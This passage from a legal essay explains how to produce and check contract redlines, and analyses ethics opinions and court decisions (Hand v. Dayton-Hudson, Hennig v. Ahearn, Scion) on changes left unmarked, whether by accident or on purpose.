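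Changes to tables can also go unmarked or be hard to find. In *How do I remove the warning* (2015), a Word 2013 user asked how to turn off the message "this action will not be marked as a change", which appeared whenever he merged or split cells with tracking on. The answer was that he could not, because the message was there to warn him that Word was not tracking the edit. His recipient would see no such warning. Some comparison programs show a one-digit change by deleting and reinserting the whole row, which makes the new digit hard to find. For a price schedule, it is simplest to list each old and new figure in the note.

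The comparison settings also matter. Microsoft's *_Application.CompareDocuments Method*, a reference page for programmers, lists separate switches for formatting, capital letters, white space, tables, headers, footnotes, text boxes, fields, comments and moves. Turning any of these off can hide an important change. A capital letter can turn ordinary "services" into the defined term "Services", a footnote can contain an exception to a price, and the indentation of a closing phrase under a list may decide whether it qualifies every item or only the last.

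The sender should therefore set the comparison to show every type of change for his own check. If formatting changes make the result hard to read, he can make a second comparison for the recipient that leaves out formatting, and say so in the note.

Sometimes no setting will produce a readable redline. A commenter on Adams's *Document Comparison* compares early-round redlines to a battlefield and thinks they persuade readers that the parties are getting nowhere. Hunter and Herbert also think some substantive changes aren't worth the effort of redlining, and they recommend a list of issues with priorities and proposed solutions. Such a list helps the parties agree on what they want, but once one of them puts that agreement into contract language, the other still needs to see what changed.

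### The recipient's check

The recipient compares her own saved copy of the version she last sent with the other side's clean copy. If the other side has sent only a tracked file, she first accepts all the changes in a copy of it. One of Adams's commenters says this takes him "all of two minutes". Mitchell nearly always makes his own redline even when he has received one, and puts his initials in its file name ("KEM generated") to tell the two apart.

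She should use the copy from her own records, not the "original" that the other side attaches, because a mistaken or altered baseline would defeat the check. Then she checks her comparison against the redline she received. The mill's lawyer would find 14 changes in her comparison and 13 in the redline, and the missing one would be the cap.

Totals of tracked changes are only a first clue, because two programs may count the same edits differently, and a missing mark and an unnecessary one cancel out. Microsoft says Word's Reviewing Pane shows the number of *visible* tracked changes, so a reader who has hidden one reviewer's edits may see too low a number.

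Some edits are marked only with formatting, so Word does not treat them as tracked changes. One commenter complained about British lawyers who tracked some of their changes and merely highlighted others in yellow. In a forum thread started by khirzelli (2023), a moderator pointed out that ordinary text can be formatted to look like a tracked change, and that the Revisions pane will then show nothing. A recipient who steps through such a draft with Word's "Next" button will skip these edits, even though they are visible on the page.

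A mismatch does not prove bad faith, because the sender may have used an intermediate draft as the baseline or forgotten to turn on tracked changes. ACC Docket's *Avoid These 4 Rage-Inducing Redline Faux Pas for More Efficient Contract Negotiations* reports the advice of Nada Alnajafi, an in-house lawyer who wrote a book on redlining etiquette. She tells recipients not to assume the worst right away or ignore the change, and to raise it in a call if it is material.

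The recipient should run the comparison again on the version for signature. Some lawyers who trust the other side skip it on ordinary turns, but one lawyer who is relaxed about this still insists on a check before finalising. The recipient should compare the signature version with the last version she checked, which may be several turns old. If she checked turn 3 and skipped turns 4 and 5, a comparison with turn 5 will not reveal an unmarked change made at turn 4.

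### Scans and replaced pages

A signed contract often comes back as a scan, which Word cannot compare with the agreed draft because it is an image. Software can convert the image to text, but it will misread some characters. These errors will appear as false differences in the comparison and could occasionally hide a real one. A person should therefore check the figures, dates, names and every "not" against the agreed draft by eye. In a contract like the haulier's, this check would start with the number of months in the liability clause.

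She also needs to look at every page. Checking only the signature page would have missed the page that the Chanel employee retyped. The signed copy is harder to check than the last draft the parties exchange, and people rarely expect changes in it. A commenter on Adams's post discussing the Chanel case thought that the recipient can compare the last draft but not the signed copy, which overstates the difficulty of checking a scan.

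Chanel would have been in a better position if it had compared the release with its own draft before paying the severance. A party that signs second can make the comparison before it signs. One that signs first should ask for the complete document back, not just the signature page, and check it before performing the contract.

### Locked files, certificates and promises

Negotiators have tried to make unmarked changes harder to introduce, for example by locking tracking with a password. According to Microsoft, the lock also stops people from accepting or rejecting changes. *Tracked Changes*, a help-desk page from Princeton Theological Seminary, adds that the password is "not a security feature" but discourages people from switching tracking off.

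Locking Track Changes on is only a mild deterrent, because the text of a locked file can be inserted into a new, unlocked document, as one of Adams's commenters explains. The lock does prevent people from turning tracking off by accident. But it also annoys people, and at least one lawyer refuses to accept locked documents. Another locks his drafts and still compares them when they come back, which seems right. WordTips' *Locking Track Changes On* offers the simpler alternative of skipping tracking, keeping a copy of the file and comparing it with whatever comes back.

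Some law firms send redlines as PDFs. ACC Docket reports that their lawyers commonly say they do this because they do not trust the other parties. But a recipient can convert a PDF into an editable file, so the format mostly just slows the recipient down.

Publishers of standard forms can build disclosure into the form. AIA Contract Documents publishes construction contracts that carry the name of the American Institute of Architects. When someone edits a form in the publisher's software, the final version shows the changes either in the text or in a separate report, according to AIA Contract Documents' *FAQs*. A notice printed on one of these contracts states that the author may have revised the standard text. A line in the margin marks the revisions, but it also marks places where the author only filled in a name or a date, so a careful reader will ask for the report.

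The publisher also offers a certificate, D401, which an authorised person signs to confirm that the form is genuine and that all modifications have been disclosed. It covers only one finished version, so any later edit requires a new certificate. AIA Contract Documents' *What Is a Certified AIA Contract Document?* describes a general contractor who copied a subcontract outside the software and, without disclosing it, removed rights that subcontractors usually have. The publisher, which sells the software, argues that certification would have made those changes visible. A contractor who means to deceive is unlikely to ask for a certificate, but a subcontractor who knows to expect one would notice that it was missing.

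Parties can also address unmarked changes in the contract itself. A commenter on *Document-Comparison Etiquette* quotes a clause from one of his negotiations under which each party, by signing, represents that it made no changes to the final draft provided for signature except those it expressly pointed out in writing, for example in a redline or an email. He has not adopted the clause himself, but thinks it is a good way to make parties address the issue. With the clause in place, the recipient does not have to argue about what the sender implied by sending a redline.

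The main objection to the clause is that honest people misuse Word. If the clause covers every turn, a negotiator who has once clicked "Reject" may have signed a false statement without knowing it. The commenter who raised this under Adams's Chanel post suggested limiting the promise to changes between the last draft the parties exchanged and the signed copy. Another practitioner accepted the point about incompetence but still liked having the broader promise, and often ran his own comparisons too.

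The narrower clause is better because few people have an innocent reason to edit a contract after both sides have settled its form, and the recipient is least likely to check then. But the clause is no more secure than the rest of the document, since someone who retypes one page could replace the page that contains the clause too.

### The argument from comparison software

Anyone with Word can compare two drafts in minutes, and a prudent recipient will do so even if she has received a redline. The sender should still mark his changes, though one of Adams's commenters comes close to suggesting otherwise. He writes that ensuring he can see the other lawyer's changes is "my job", and that he could not imagine telling a client he had missed one because the other side ignored redlining etiquette.

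This is sound advice for recipients because they have a duty to read the contract, but it does not excuse the sender from marking the changes.

The time that checking takes is not a strong reply on its own. An ACC Docket article calls running one's own redlines "extremely time-consuming", but it promotes negotiation software, and it is describing keeping a master document and entering both sides' changes in it, which takes much longer than running a comparison. A stronger reply is that one comparison by the sender can serve everyone. If a loan agreement goes to ten lenders who have all seen the same last draft, one redline from the borrower's lawyer saves ten lawyers from each making the same one. The sender also has the list of intended edits, so he can recognise an accidental change. The mill's lawyer can see that the cap has fallen but cannot tell that the haulier never approved it.

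The argument is weakest when the recipient has no lawyer or no suitable software. The owner of the bakery may read drafts on her phone between batches and never have heard of Word's Compare command. Even in-house legal departments told Adams they could not afford the specialist programs. A rule that left all the checking to recipients would hardly affect large law firms and would mostly hurt people like the baker.

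Comparison software does not excuse sending an incomplete redline. At most, it might justify sending a clean copy with a note saying "we have not marked our changes, so please compare". Some commenters would find that rude, but it misleads nobody. A party who sends a redline is telling the recipient that every change is marked, and if one is not, that claim is false even if the recipient can check it. Similarly, a mill that prints "25 kg" on a 23 kg sack has misdescribed the flour even if the bakery owns scales. One commenter thought that a party who marks most of his changes but leaves a crucial one unmarked may be committing fraud, although the other side would have to prove intent.

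Software also makes the sender's task easier. Omissions were easy to excuse when lawyers compared drafts by eye, but a sender who can now find every difference in a few minutes has less excuse for sending an unchecked redline.

It is harder to say how much checking is worthwhile, because practitioners offer only anecdotes about how often senders leave changes unmarked or recipients catch them. The anecdotes conflict. Adams's correspondent said incomplete markups happened to him "routinely", while another lawyer could not remember ever receiving a comparison that showed only some of the changes.

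The liability cap gives a rough idea of how common such changes would have to be for checking to be worthwhile. Suppose the mill's lawyer charges $300 an hour and spends 12 minutes comparing the draft and reading the result, at a cost of $60. Suppose also that there is a one in twenty chance of a $300,000 loss for which the haulier is liable. The lower cap would then cost the mill $9,000 on average, one-twentieth of $180,000. On those figures, the check pays for itself if more than about one draft in 150 contains an unmarked change of that size that the mill would otherwise miss. The anecdotes don't show whether the true rate is higher or lower, but 12 minutes is a small amount of time to spend on a contract whose cap is worth arguing about.

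## Correcting a change that was left unmarked by accident

A sender who checks an old redline may find that the other side never saw one of his changes. He did nothing dishonest when he sent the draft, but he now knows that the other side has a false picture of it. In Formal Opinion 2013-189, which concerns the sale of a company, California's ethics committee considered what he must do next. The committee first published a draft for comment, *Formal Opinion Interim No. 11-0002* (State Bar of California), which differs from the final text on one important point. Spahn's *Confidentiality* (2016), a set of teaching materials for lawyers, quotes the final text at length.

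### The promise worth $1

The buyer in the opinion will pay $5 million for the company and wants the seller to promise not to compete with it afterwards. The parties have agreed on both points in concept and left the contract to their lawyers. The buyer's lawyer writes a 50-page first draft. A section near the front allocates $3 million of the price to the company and $2 million to the promise. Under a section near the back, if the seller breaks the promise, the buyer gets back only the amount allocated to the promise.

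A reader has to read the two sections together to see what the promise is worth. Under the first draft, a seller who opens a rival company owes the buyer $2 million. If someone cuts the amount allocated to the promise to $1 and moves the rest to the company being sold, the buyer still pays $5 million and the promise stays in the contract, but a seller who breaks it owes only $1.

In Scenario A of the opinion, the buyer's lawyer makes that cut herself. The seller's lawyer has passed on a tax adviser's comment that payments for the promise get worse tax treatment than payments for the company. Apparently in response, the buyer's lawyer shifts all but $1 of the payment for the promise to the payment for the company. The seller's lawyer sees how this affects the remedy and tells the seller, who instructs him to keep quiet. He does, and the parties sign.

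In Scenario B, the seller's lawyer cuts the allocation to $1, intending to make the promise meaningless. He doesn't mean to hide the change, but his redline doesn't show it. He later discovers the omission and tells the seller, who again wants him to say nothing. He obeys, and the parties sign.

The committee found no violation in Scenario A. Lawyers generally have no duty to correct the other side's mistakes, and the seller's lawyer had done nothing to induce this one. The parties had never agreed how to split the price, and the contract contained the promise they had agreed on. In its draft opinion, the committee added that it was not deciding whether such silence was offensive or unprofessional. The headline of Bloomberg Law's *Attorney Need Not Alert Opposing Counsel To Error Where Lawyer Didn’t Induce* (2013) covers only this scenario, so a lawyer who read only the headline would miss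 the half of the opinion that concerns redlines.

In B, the lawyer commits no violation before he discovers the defect. Under the committee's draft, his silence after the discovery "is" deceit and active concealment, and possibly fraud. The final opinion, as Spahn quotes it, softened this to "might be" deceit, active concealment or fraud, depending on the facts and circumstances. It also makes clear that a deliberately defective redline would have been deceitful from the start.

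A lawyer who relies on the draft will therefore overstate the rule. It should matter whether the buyer's lawyer already knows of the change. If she has written back that her client will accept the $1, she has no false belief left to correct. But it is hard to see what would excuse silence on the committee's own facts, because the change removes nearly all the value of the promise and the seller's lawyer knows that his redline didn't show it. The risk to him is also serious. Under the California statutes the committee cites, a lawyer can be suspended or disbarred for dishonesty, and deceit intended to deceive a party is a misdemeanour.

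### Why it matters who caused the mistake

In both scenarios, the buyer gets the same worthless promise and the seller's lawyer knows it. He is excused only in A because the buyer's lawyer has made a different mistake in each. In A, she typed the $1 herself and failed to work out its effect. In B, she thinks the figure is still $2 million because of the redline he sent her.

The committee relied on the law of half-truths. Someone who speaks without a duty to do so must not leave out facts that materially qualify what he says. One of its authorities was *Vega v. Jones, Day, Reavis & Pogue*, a 2004 California appeal court decision. A law firm acting for the buyer in a merger had given the other side disclosure schedules about a financing deal, allegedly without the deal's "toxic" terms. A shareholder who had exchanged his shares in the merger sued the firm for fraud. The firm argued that it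 had no duty to disclose those terms to an adverse party. The court let the fraud claim proceed, because a firm that undertakes to disclose a transaction may not conceal a material part of it.

A redline is a similar undertaking, since it represents every unmarked figure as unchanged. The seller's lawyer believed his redline was accurate when he sent it. Once he learns that it is not, staying silent lets the buyer's lawyer rely on a statement of his that he knows is false, and the accident no longer excuses him. The committee's draft cites 2002 guidelines from the American Bar Association's litigation section that make the same distinction. Lawyers have no general duty to correct the other side's erroneous assumptions, but they should correct mistakes that they or their clients induced.

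The distinction also has a practical justification. In A, the seller's lawyer can't be sure that the buyer's lawyer has made a mistake. The buyer may think the seller is too old to start another company, and may have accepted a weak promise in return for something else. If the seller's lawyer explains to her what her own clause does, he also comes close to advising both sides. A Michigan appeal court refused to put a lawyer in that position in *Clark v. Progressive Insurance* (2015), which Spahn describes. A woman hurt in a car accident settled with an insurer for $78,000, then received a hospital bill for about $28,000. She argued that the insurer should have mentioned the bill before she settled. The court blamed her own lawyer for not protecting her and would not make opposing counsel responsible for advising her which claims to include.

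Neither difficulty arises in B. The seller's lawyer knows what his redline left out, and he can correct it without advising anyone. He has to tell the buyer's lawyer that the allocation has gone from $2 million to $1, but on the committee's reasoning in A, he probably doesn't have to add that this makes the remedy clause forty pages later practically worthless. If she sees the new figure and misses its effect, she is in the same position as if the redline had shown the change.

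The distinction is harder to apply when both lawyers contributed to the mistake. In A, the buyer's lawyer made the change after the seller's lawyer passed on a comment about tax. The committee did not treat the comment as inducing her error, presumably because it was true and did not concern the remedy. If the seller's lawyer had written "moving the money will affect only the tax", he would have helped cause the mistake, and his silence would look much more like the silence in B.

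### When the client forbids the correction

Under the California opinion, a lawyer who has told his client about the omission must obey an instruction not to disclose it, but he may have to withdraw if keeping quiet would violate his own duties. Spahn also quotes a later California opinion that cites this one and is stricter. Under that opinion, the lawyer should first counsel the client against the misrepresentation and must withdraw if the client still refuses, because he may neither disclose without consent nor take part in the deception. Withdrawal protects the lawyer better than the buyer, who may learn only that the seller has changed lawyers.

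Elsewhere the lawyer may have more freedom to speak. Duhl discusses a lawyer helping a client sell a bookstore. The contract describes the store's finances accurately when the parties sign it, but sales fall sharply before closing, and the client wants to certify the old figures anyway. Duhl argues that under the Model Rules the lawyer must persuade the client to disclose the new figures, disclose them himself, or withdraw. Since 2003 the Model Rules have contained an exception to confidentiality that, on Duhl's reading, allows a lawyer who withdraws to warn the buyer if this is necessary to prevent substantial financial injury. Duhl thinks that withdrawing and warning the buyer is probably the most prudent course. An incomplete redline was false from the beginning, unlike the bookstore's figures, but in both cases the lawyer discovers before the deal is done that the other side is relying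 on something untrue.

Maryland goes further. In *Ethics Docket No. 1989-44* (1989), the Maryland State Bar Association's committee noted that if a false statement by the lawyer or client had caused the other side's mistake, the lawyer would have had to reveal it despite his duty of confidentiality. So a lawyer whose client forbids him to correct a redline may have to withdraw without disclosing the change in California, may be free to disclose it under the Model Rules, and probably has to disclose it in Maryland.

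Many lawyers could avoid this confrontation by asking the seller which term he wants instead of "Shall we tell them?", which makes it easy for him to say no. He can propose an allocation of $1 and show the change, or he can go back to $2 million. He is not entitled to have the buyer agree to $1 while believing that the allocation is $2 million.

### When the other side leaves out an agreed term

A *scrivener's error* is a mistake in writing down terms that the parties have already agreed on. The California committee expressly left such errors aside in its draft. Spahn nevertheless treats Scenario B as one, and lists a failure to highlight a change among his examples. The label doesn't fit B well because the lawyers in both A and B were still negotiating the allocation.

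The leading American opinion on scrivener's errors is the American Bar Association's Informal Opinion 86-1518, from 1986. As Duhl recounts it, B's lawyer accidentally left a material provision out of the final contract, and B would not have agreed to the deal without it. A's lawyer noticed. The ABA's committee concluded that A's lawyer should contact B's lawyer to correct the error and did not need to consult A. A had already agreed to the provision, so A had no decision left to make and no right to take unfair advantage of the error.

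Suppose the mill has agreed to replace damp flour, and the bakery's lawyer forgets to include the clause. The mill's lawyer can call her about the omission without asking the mill first, because the mill has already agreed to the term.

The State Bar of New Mexico applied the same reasoning to a payment. An insurance company had offered an injured person $1,400, and his lawyer was threatening to sue unless it paid $10,000. When the company sent a cheque for $14,000, the State Bar advised the lawyer to disclose the apparent error, even though the company had been trying to settle for very little.

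An express rule bars Australian solicitors from taking unfair advantage of another person's obvious error to obtain a benefit that has no supportable foundation in law or fact. The Queensland Law Society's *Taking unfair advantage of drafting errors* reaches much the same result as the ABA, but recommends getting the client's express permission before calling the other solicitor. If the client refuses, the solicitor must withdraw and generally must still keep the client's confidence.

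In *In re Gallagher* (2001), the Oregon Supreme Court disciplined a lawyer for exploiting a mistake of this kind. Daniel Gallagher represented a woman who ran a livestock business in a dispute over breeding fees and a horse she had sold. The other side agreed to pay $1,400 and return the horse. Its lawyer then sent two cheques left over from an earlier offer, under which his client would have kept the horse. The cheques totalled $2,210, which was $810 too much.

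Gallagher had his client endorse both cheques, kept part of the money for his fees, gave her the rest, and insisted on getting the horse back as well. He also wrote a letter accepting the "offer" and describing part of the money as payment for services the parties had never discussed. The other lawyer asked for the money back, and Gallagher refused.

The court found the covering letter ambiguous, but Gallagher had admitted to investigators that he knew the amounts were a mistake, so he had a duty to clarify the offer before he paid out the money. The court suspended him for two years, partly because he had lied repeatedly to the bar about where the money went. In an earlier Oregon case the court discussed, a lawyer who kept a duplicate settlement payment received only a public reprimand. Gallagher's client did not profit. An arbitrator let the other side keep the horse and awarded it $3,748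 in legal fees, although the parties later settled.

### Where the authorities conflict

Maryland's Opinion 89-44 is hard to reconcile with the ABA's. A lawyer told a Maryland State Bar Association committee that contracts drafted by opposing counsel left out some terms the lawyer believed both sides had agreed to. The omission helped his client, who told him not to mention it. The committee advised that he had no duty to reveal it and had to obey the client. Neither he nor the client had made a false statement or caused the omission.

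| Authority | Who made the mistake | Had the parties agreed on the term? | Must the lawyer tell the other side? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, Scenario A | The other side | No | No |
| California, Scenario B | The lawyer himself | No | Silence may be deceit, depending on the facts |
| ABA 86-1518 | The other side | Yes | He should, and need not ask his client |
| Oregon Supreme Court | The other side | Yes, on $1,400 | Yes, before paying out the money |
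| Maryland State Bar Association | The other side | Yes, as the lawyer understood it | No, and he must obey his client |

Maryland's opinion contradicts the ABA opinion, but California's Scenario A doesn't, because the parties in Scenario A had not agreed on the allocation. The conflict doesn't depend on the Maryland committee's suggestion that opposing counsel may have thought the missing terms were never part of the deal, since the committee reached the same answer on the assumption that he had simply been negligent. Gallagher did more than keep quiet, so his case doesn't settle whether silence alone would have been misconduct.

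The best argument for Maryland's position is that a lawyer can be wrong about what the parties agreed. In 2013 the San Francisco Bay Area's transit system and its unions had a labour contract that gave workers up to six weeks of paid family leave. Management called the provision a clerical error that it had never agreed to, and the unions replied that management's negotiators had known about it. Spahn cites a newspaper report of the dispute as an example of how such mistakes happen. A lawyer who takes a term like that for an error and changes it without asking may give away something his client won.

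That is a reason to check the notes and ask the client, but it doesn't justify silence once the agreement is clear. In *Correcting Errors*, an article for the Maryland bar's journal, Grossman and Boltz argue that the lawyer must speak up when negotiations are over and only the writing remains. They suggest treating his assent to the document as a warranty that, as far as he knows, it reflects the deal. This seems right, since the correction takes away nothing the client bargained for, and Maryland's committee told the lawyer to warn his client that the other side might sue to reform the contracts.

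The conflict hardly helps a sender who has left his own change unmarked, because Maryland's exception for false statements would cover a misleading redline. The Queensland Law Society also mentions a 2012 decision, *Equititrust v Willaire*, in which a judge called it unconscionable for a solicitor not to point out an amendment inserted into a settled draft.

### Before signature

A sender who finds the omission before anyone has signed can usually repair it with one email.

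1. Look for other omissions. Whatever hid one change may have hidden more, so compare the draft that went out with the version the other side had before it. If the parties have exchanged drafts since then, find where the unmarked words now stand in the latest one.

2. Hold back the signature page. The sender should not sign, or release a page his client has already signed, while the other side is relying on the bad redline.

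3. Tell the client, and offer the choice between showing the change and taking it out. A lawyer whose client refuses both should get advice on withdrawal, and on whether the rules of his state let him disclose.

4. Write to the other side and attach a corrected redline. The bakery's lawyer, who forgot to switch tracking back on, could write: "Our redline of 3 March left out one change. In clause 4 we replaced 'pays for' with 'places', so the 20 days would run from the order rather than from payment. I attach a corrected redline." She should put the old and new words in the email itself. If she merely sends "an updated redline", the mill may file it unread.

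5. Treat the clause as open. The mill did not accept "places" by leaving it alone, since it didn't know the word was there. It may also want to reconsider something it conceded in the meantime. If it agreed to 20 days because it expected payment first, the bakery can't fairly hold it to the 20 days.

Even if the sender restores the old wording, a short note is sensible, because the other side may have saved the draft with the unmarked change as its baseline.

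A business owner who negotiates without a lawyer can follow the same steps, except for the advice on withdrawal. Lawyers' conduct rules don't bind her, but the State Bar of California notes in its draft that the law of fraud is the same for lawyers as for everyone else.

### After signature

The authorities give less guidance on cases where the lawyer discovers the change after signing. In Scenario B, the lawyer knew before the parties signed. A lawyer who finds out a month later did not knowingly let anyone sign a misleading document, though he may now be helping his client profit from one.

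One older opinion, Virginia CLE's *LEO* (1984), favours the client. A lawyer had prepared a court decree that accidentally released the other side's entire claim, when the court had ruled on only part of it. Once the decree was final, the Virginia committee let him rely on it because he had not intentionally misstated anything, but he had to concede the facts if his opponent raised the mistake. A lawyer whose own redline misled the other side has a weaker case for the same leniency.

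The Los Angeles County Bar Association took a less permissive view when a party overpaid under a settlement. In an opinion that the State Bar of California quotes, it advised the recipient's lawyer to tell the client about the overpayment and urge the client to disclose it and return the money. If the client refuses, the lawyer must consider whether the silence amounts to fraud and whether he may or must withdraw. That approach fits an unmarked change discovered after signing and leads to the following steps.

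1. Preserve both drafts, the defective redline and the emails that went with them. The file history may be the best evidence that the omission was accidental. Nobody should "fix" the signed contract by replacing a page, which would be a second unmarked change.

2. Take advice promptly. Under the ABA's Formal Opinion 481, a lawyer who has made a mistake may generally consult his firm's general counsel, another lawyer or his insurer before he informs the client, as JD Supra's *ABA Explains When a Lawyer Must Tell a Client About a Mistake* explains.

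3. Tell the client what happened and what it could cost. The other side may sue and ask a court for reformation, so the advantage may be smaller than it looks. If the contract has not yet closed, the client should hear this before money changes hands.

4. With the client's consent, tell the other side and propose a correction. According to Smart Business' *How to fix a typo or grammatical error in a contract*, the parties can correct the original and initial the revision, sign a rider that identifies the mistake, or sign a new version stating that it reforms the old one. They may also decide to keep the unmarked term now that both know about it, and should record that in writing too.

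5. Do not enforce the term in the meantime. If the mill is still waiting for payment and the bakery demands flour under the word "places", the bakery is knowingly using the omission to its advantage, and it will have trouble calling it an innocent mistake later.

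## What courts and disciplinary bodies do after signature

A party who finds an unmarked change after signing is normally bound by it, because the duty to read means her signature covers the whole text, including the parts she never looked at. Courts make exceptions if the other side deceived her about the text or, in some states, if it knew she was mistaken about it and kept quiet. She therefore has to prove what the other side knew, often years later and from old emails, and usually has to explain why she didn't notice the change herself.

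### The duty to read and its exceptions

The best justification for the duty to read is that other people rely on signatures. Suppose the mill signs a three-year contract with the bakery at a fixed price, the price of wheat doubles, and the mill says it never read the price clause. The bakery can't check whether this is true, and it has already set its own prices and turned away another supplier. If courts accepted the excuse, anyone who regretted a contract could escape it by claiming not to have read it.

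That justification does not help a party that hid the change it now wants to enforce. If the bakery quietly lowers the price in the last draft, it knows that the mill thinks it is signing different terms, so a court has no honest reliance to protect.

The exceptions appear in the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, the American Law Institute's summary of American contract law. Courts often follow it, although it is not legislation. Section 161 lists the situations in which silence counts as a false assertion. In one, a person knows that speaking up would correct the other party's mistake about what a written agreement contains. In another, he knows he has to speak to keep an earlier statement of his from being a misrepresentation. A lawyer who discovers before signature that his redline left out a change is probably in both situations.

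Under section 166, a court may reform a document "to express the terms of the agreement as asserted" if a fraudulent misrepresentation about its contents induced a party to agree to it. Judge Deininger (1999) quotes one of the section's illustrations in *Hennig v. Ahearn*, a Wisconsin appeal decision. A buyer makes a written offer of $100,000 for some land. He knows that the seller wrongly thinks the offer obliges him to take over an existing mortgage, but he says nothing for fear of losing the deal. If the seller signs, a court will add the mortgage term at her request.

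The deceived party must also have been justified in relying on what she was led to believe, but this doesn't require careful reading. Under section 172, her fault in not discovering the truth counts against her only if she acted in bad faith or fell short of reasonable standards of fair dealing. According to the official comment, she gets no relief if a "cursory examination" would have shown her the truth, but she can still get relief if she merely failed to investigate.

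Deininger describes an earlier Wisconsin case that the signer lost. The buyers of a property told the seller that a document was an agreement to return a security deposit, but it was a standard form clearly labelled as a quit-claim deed, which transfers whatever interest the signer has in the property. The seller was an experienced, licensed estate agent with ten or fifteen minutes to read it, and the court held him to the deed. A few words inside a long definition are much harder to spot than a title at the top of a form.

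### A release copied to look like the original

John Hand, a lawyer who had worked for the retailer Dayton-Hudson since 1967, lost his job in February 1982. The company offered him $38,000 to release it from any claims. He refused, saying his employment contract already entitled him to the money. The company had a release drawn up on its own terms anyway and gave him until 20 March to accept. On 19 March he told the company he was prepared to sign a release. He met its agent that day, and they both signed the document Hand had brought.

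Hand had written this document himself. He had modelled it on the company's release but changed it to give up all claims "except as to claims of age discrimination and breach of contract". In December 1983 he sued the company on both grounds.

The Sixth Circuit (1985), a federal appeal court, decided the case under Michigan law. The facts were not in dispute, partly because Hand had admitted in an affidavit that he prepared the release "knowingly and deliberately" and meant to "turn the tables" on his employer. The trial judge found fraud without holding a trial, and the appeal judges agreed unanimously.

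Under Michigan law, a person can commit fraud by suppressing the truth if he has a legal or equitable duty to disclose it, and the circumstances of a business deal can create that duty. The judges thought the evidence allowed only the conclusion that Hand had committed fraud by not telling the company about his changes. They excused the company for not reading the new document. They accepted that there was a genuine dispute about whether Hand's contract already entitled him to the $38,000, but thought his fraud made the dispute irrelevant.

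The judges had more difficulty with the remedy. The trial judge had reformed the release to match the company's version, which barred both of Hand's claims. Hand objected that courts reform documents to correct a mistake by both sides, and he had made none. The majority applied a Michigan exception for a mistake on one side with "fraud or inequitable conduct on the other". It relied on a 1931 case in which a man had promised to pay "the 1928 land tax", choosing those words to leave out a highway tax that the other party didn't know about. Although he had never meant to pay the highway tax, he knew that the other party thought he would pay all the taxes, so he could not claim that they had never agreed.

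The concurring judge had no doubt about the fraud. He was satisfied that the company could have set the release aside and recovered its $38,000, but unsure whether Michigan law allowed a court to hold Hand to the company's terms. He voted to affirm because Hand had never offered to give the money back.

His doubt matters because the two remedies would have left Hand in different positions. If a court had set the release aside, Hand would have owed the company $38,000 and been free to sue it. Reformation let him keep the money but ended his claims, which was the deal he had turned down. It is odd for a court to "correct" a document by adding terms that one side had refused.

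Still, the majority probably had the better argument. Hand said he was ready to sign and then produced what looked like the company's own offer, so he has little ground to object if a court treats him as having accepted it. Cancellation would also be a weak deterrent, because someone who planted a change would risk only having to give back what he received.

### Nine words added over a weekend

Hand deceived the company through the appearance of his copy of the release. In *Hennig v. Ahearn*, the recipient relied instead on how the two sides had exchanged earlier drafts.

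Douglas Hennig ran a retirement-home business, Heartland Retirement Services, and owned 4.5 percent of it. In July 1995 the majority owner, Heartland Development, decided to sell the business. Its president, Lance Ahearn, thought the business would sell for more if its management stayed, so he offered Hennig an incentive payment for helping with the sale and staying on. The payment was a percentage, on a rising scale, of the "net equity realized" from the sale, which was roughly what Heartland Development received minus debts and selling costs.

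The lawyers exchanged five drafts between 16 and 30 November, each highlighting the changes since that side's last proposal. Ahearn's side presented the draft of 30 November as its final offer. Over the following weekend Ahearn had second thoughts and, without telling his lawyer, added nine words to the definition, so that "investment in common stock and additional paid in capital" would also be deducted before Hennig's share was calculated.

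Hennig received the new version on 5 December, already signed by Ahearn. He checked that it contained two small changes he had asked for and faxed it to his lawyer, who checked the same two changes and suggested striking out two sentences elsewhere. Neither of them read the whole five-page agreement. Hennig signed the next day. Later that month he learned that he would receive $86,880 instead of the $303,979 he was expecting.

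The two men disagreed about what had happened in between. Hennig said they had reached an oral agreement after the 30 November draft and that he found the final version on his desk. Ahearn denied discussing that draft with him. He said he had delivered the new version personally as a take-it-or-leave-it offer and had told Hennig to read it and sign by five o'clock that day, but he accepted Hennig's signature a day later.

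The trial judge dismissed the case after hearing only Hennig's evidence. He reasoned that Ahearn had no duty to point out terms that could be read in the document, and that anyone who signs without reading is negligent. The appeal court reversed. Under the Wisconsin rule, a party to a business deal must disclose a basic fact if he knows that the other side is mistaken about it and would reasonably expect to be told, because of their relationship, the customs of the trade or "other objective circumstances". A jury could find that, after two weeks of highlighted drafts, Hennig reasonably expected to be told.

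The appeal court held only that the parties' conduct "may have" created such a duty for Ahearn, depending on whom the jury believed. It ruled on the individual claims as follows.

- Hennig had enough evidence of intentional misrepresentation to put that claim to a jury.
- The court expressed no opinion on his claims for negligent and "strict responsibility" misrepresentation, because the parties had not argued them separately. The trial judge was to decide after hearing both sides' evidence whether the jury should consider them.
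- The reformation claim could go ahead. Hennig would have to show by clear and convincing evidence that he was mistaken about the final version, that Ahearn knew it and did nothing, and that the change was not apparent on a cursory examination.
- A ruling on punitive damages would have been premature.

The court also refused Ahearn's request to penalise Hennig for bringing a frivolous case. It told the trial judge to hear two kinds of evidence he had excluded: an explanation from Hennig's lawyer of why he had not reread the agreement, and expert testimony on how business executives revise contracts. A party trying to prove that she reasonably expected to see every change can therefore use negotiators' general practice as well as the history of her own drafts.

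If Ahearn's side had sent unmarked drafts from the start, Hennig would have known that he had to compare or reread each one himself. He relied instead on its earlier practice of marking changes, so the ruling is not simply a punishment for that openness. The court was worried that the opposite rule would force a party to read every word of every successive draft in case the other side had hidden a change in the last one.

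### Silence about the other side's own mistake

In Delaware, a party can lose the benefit of a mistake even if the other side's own lawyers made it. Chief Justice Steele (2013), in *Scion Breckenridge Managing Member, LLC v. ASB Allegiance Real Estate Fund*, considered a series of student-housing investments. Pension funds advised by ASB put up at least 99 percent of the money. Scion managed the properties and was supposed to receive a bonus from any profits left after the investors had earned a set return and got their capital back.

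In June 2007 a junior associate at ASB's law firm drafted the third agreement and put the first level of Scion's bonus ahead of the return of capital. Eric Bronstein, one of Scion's two founders, saw the error, understood that it helped Scion, and said nothing. The associate then copied the clause into two more agreements.

The error surfaced in 2010, when Scion asked to be bought out of a project that had lost money. The investors had put in about $47.8 million, and the project was now worth $35.5 million. Under the clause as written, Scion claimed $1.83 million, which would have given it a gain of 282 percent and ASB a loss of 30 percent. If the clause had returned the investors' capital first, Scion would have been owed less than $350,000. An ASB manager replied within half an hour that he was confused, since it seemed odd for a losing investment to produce a bonus.

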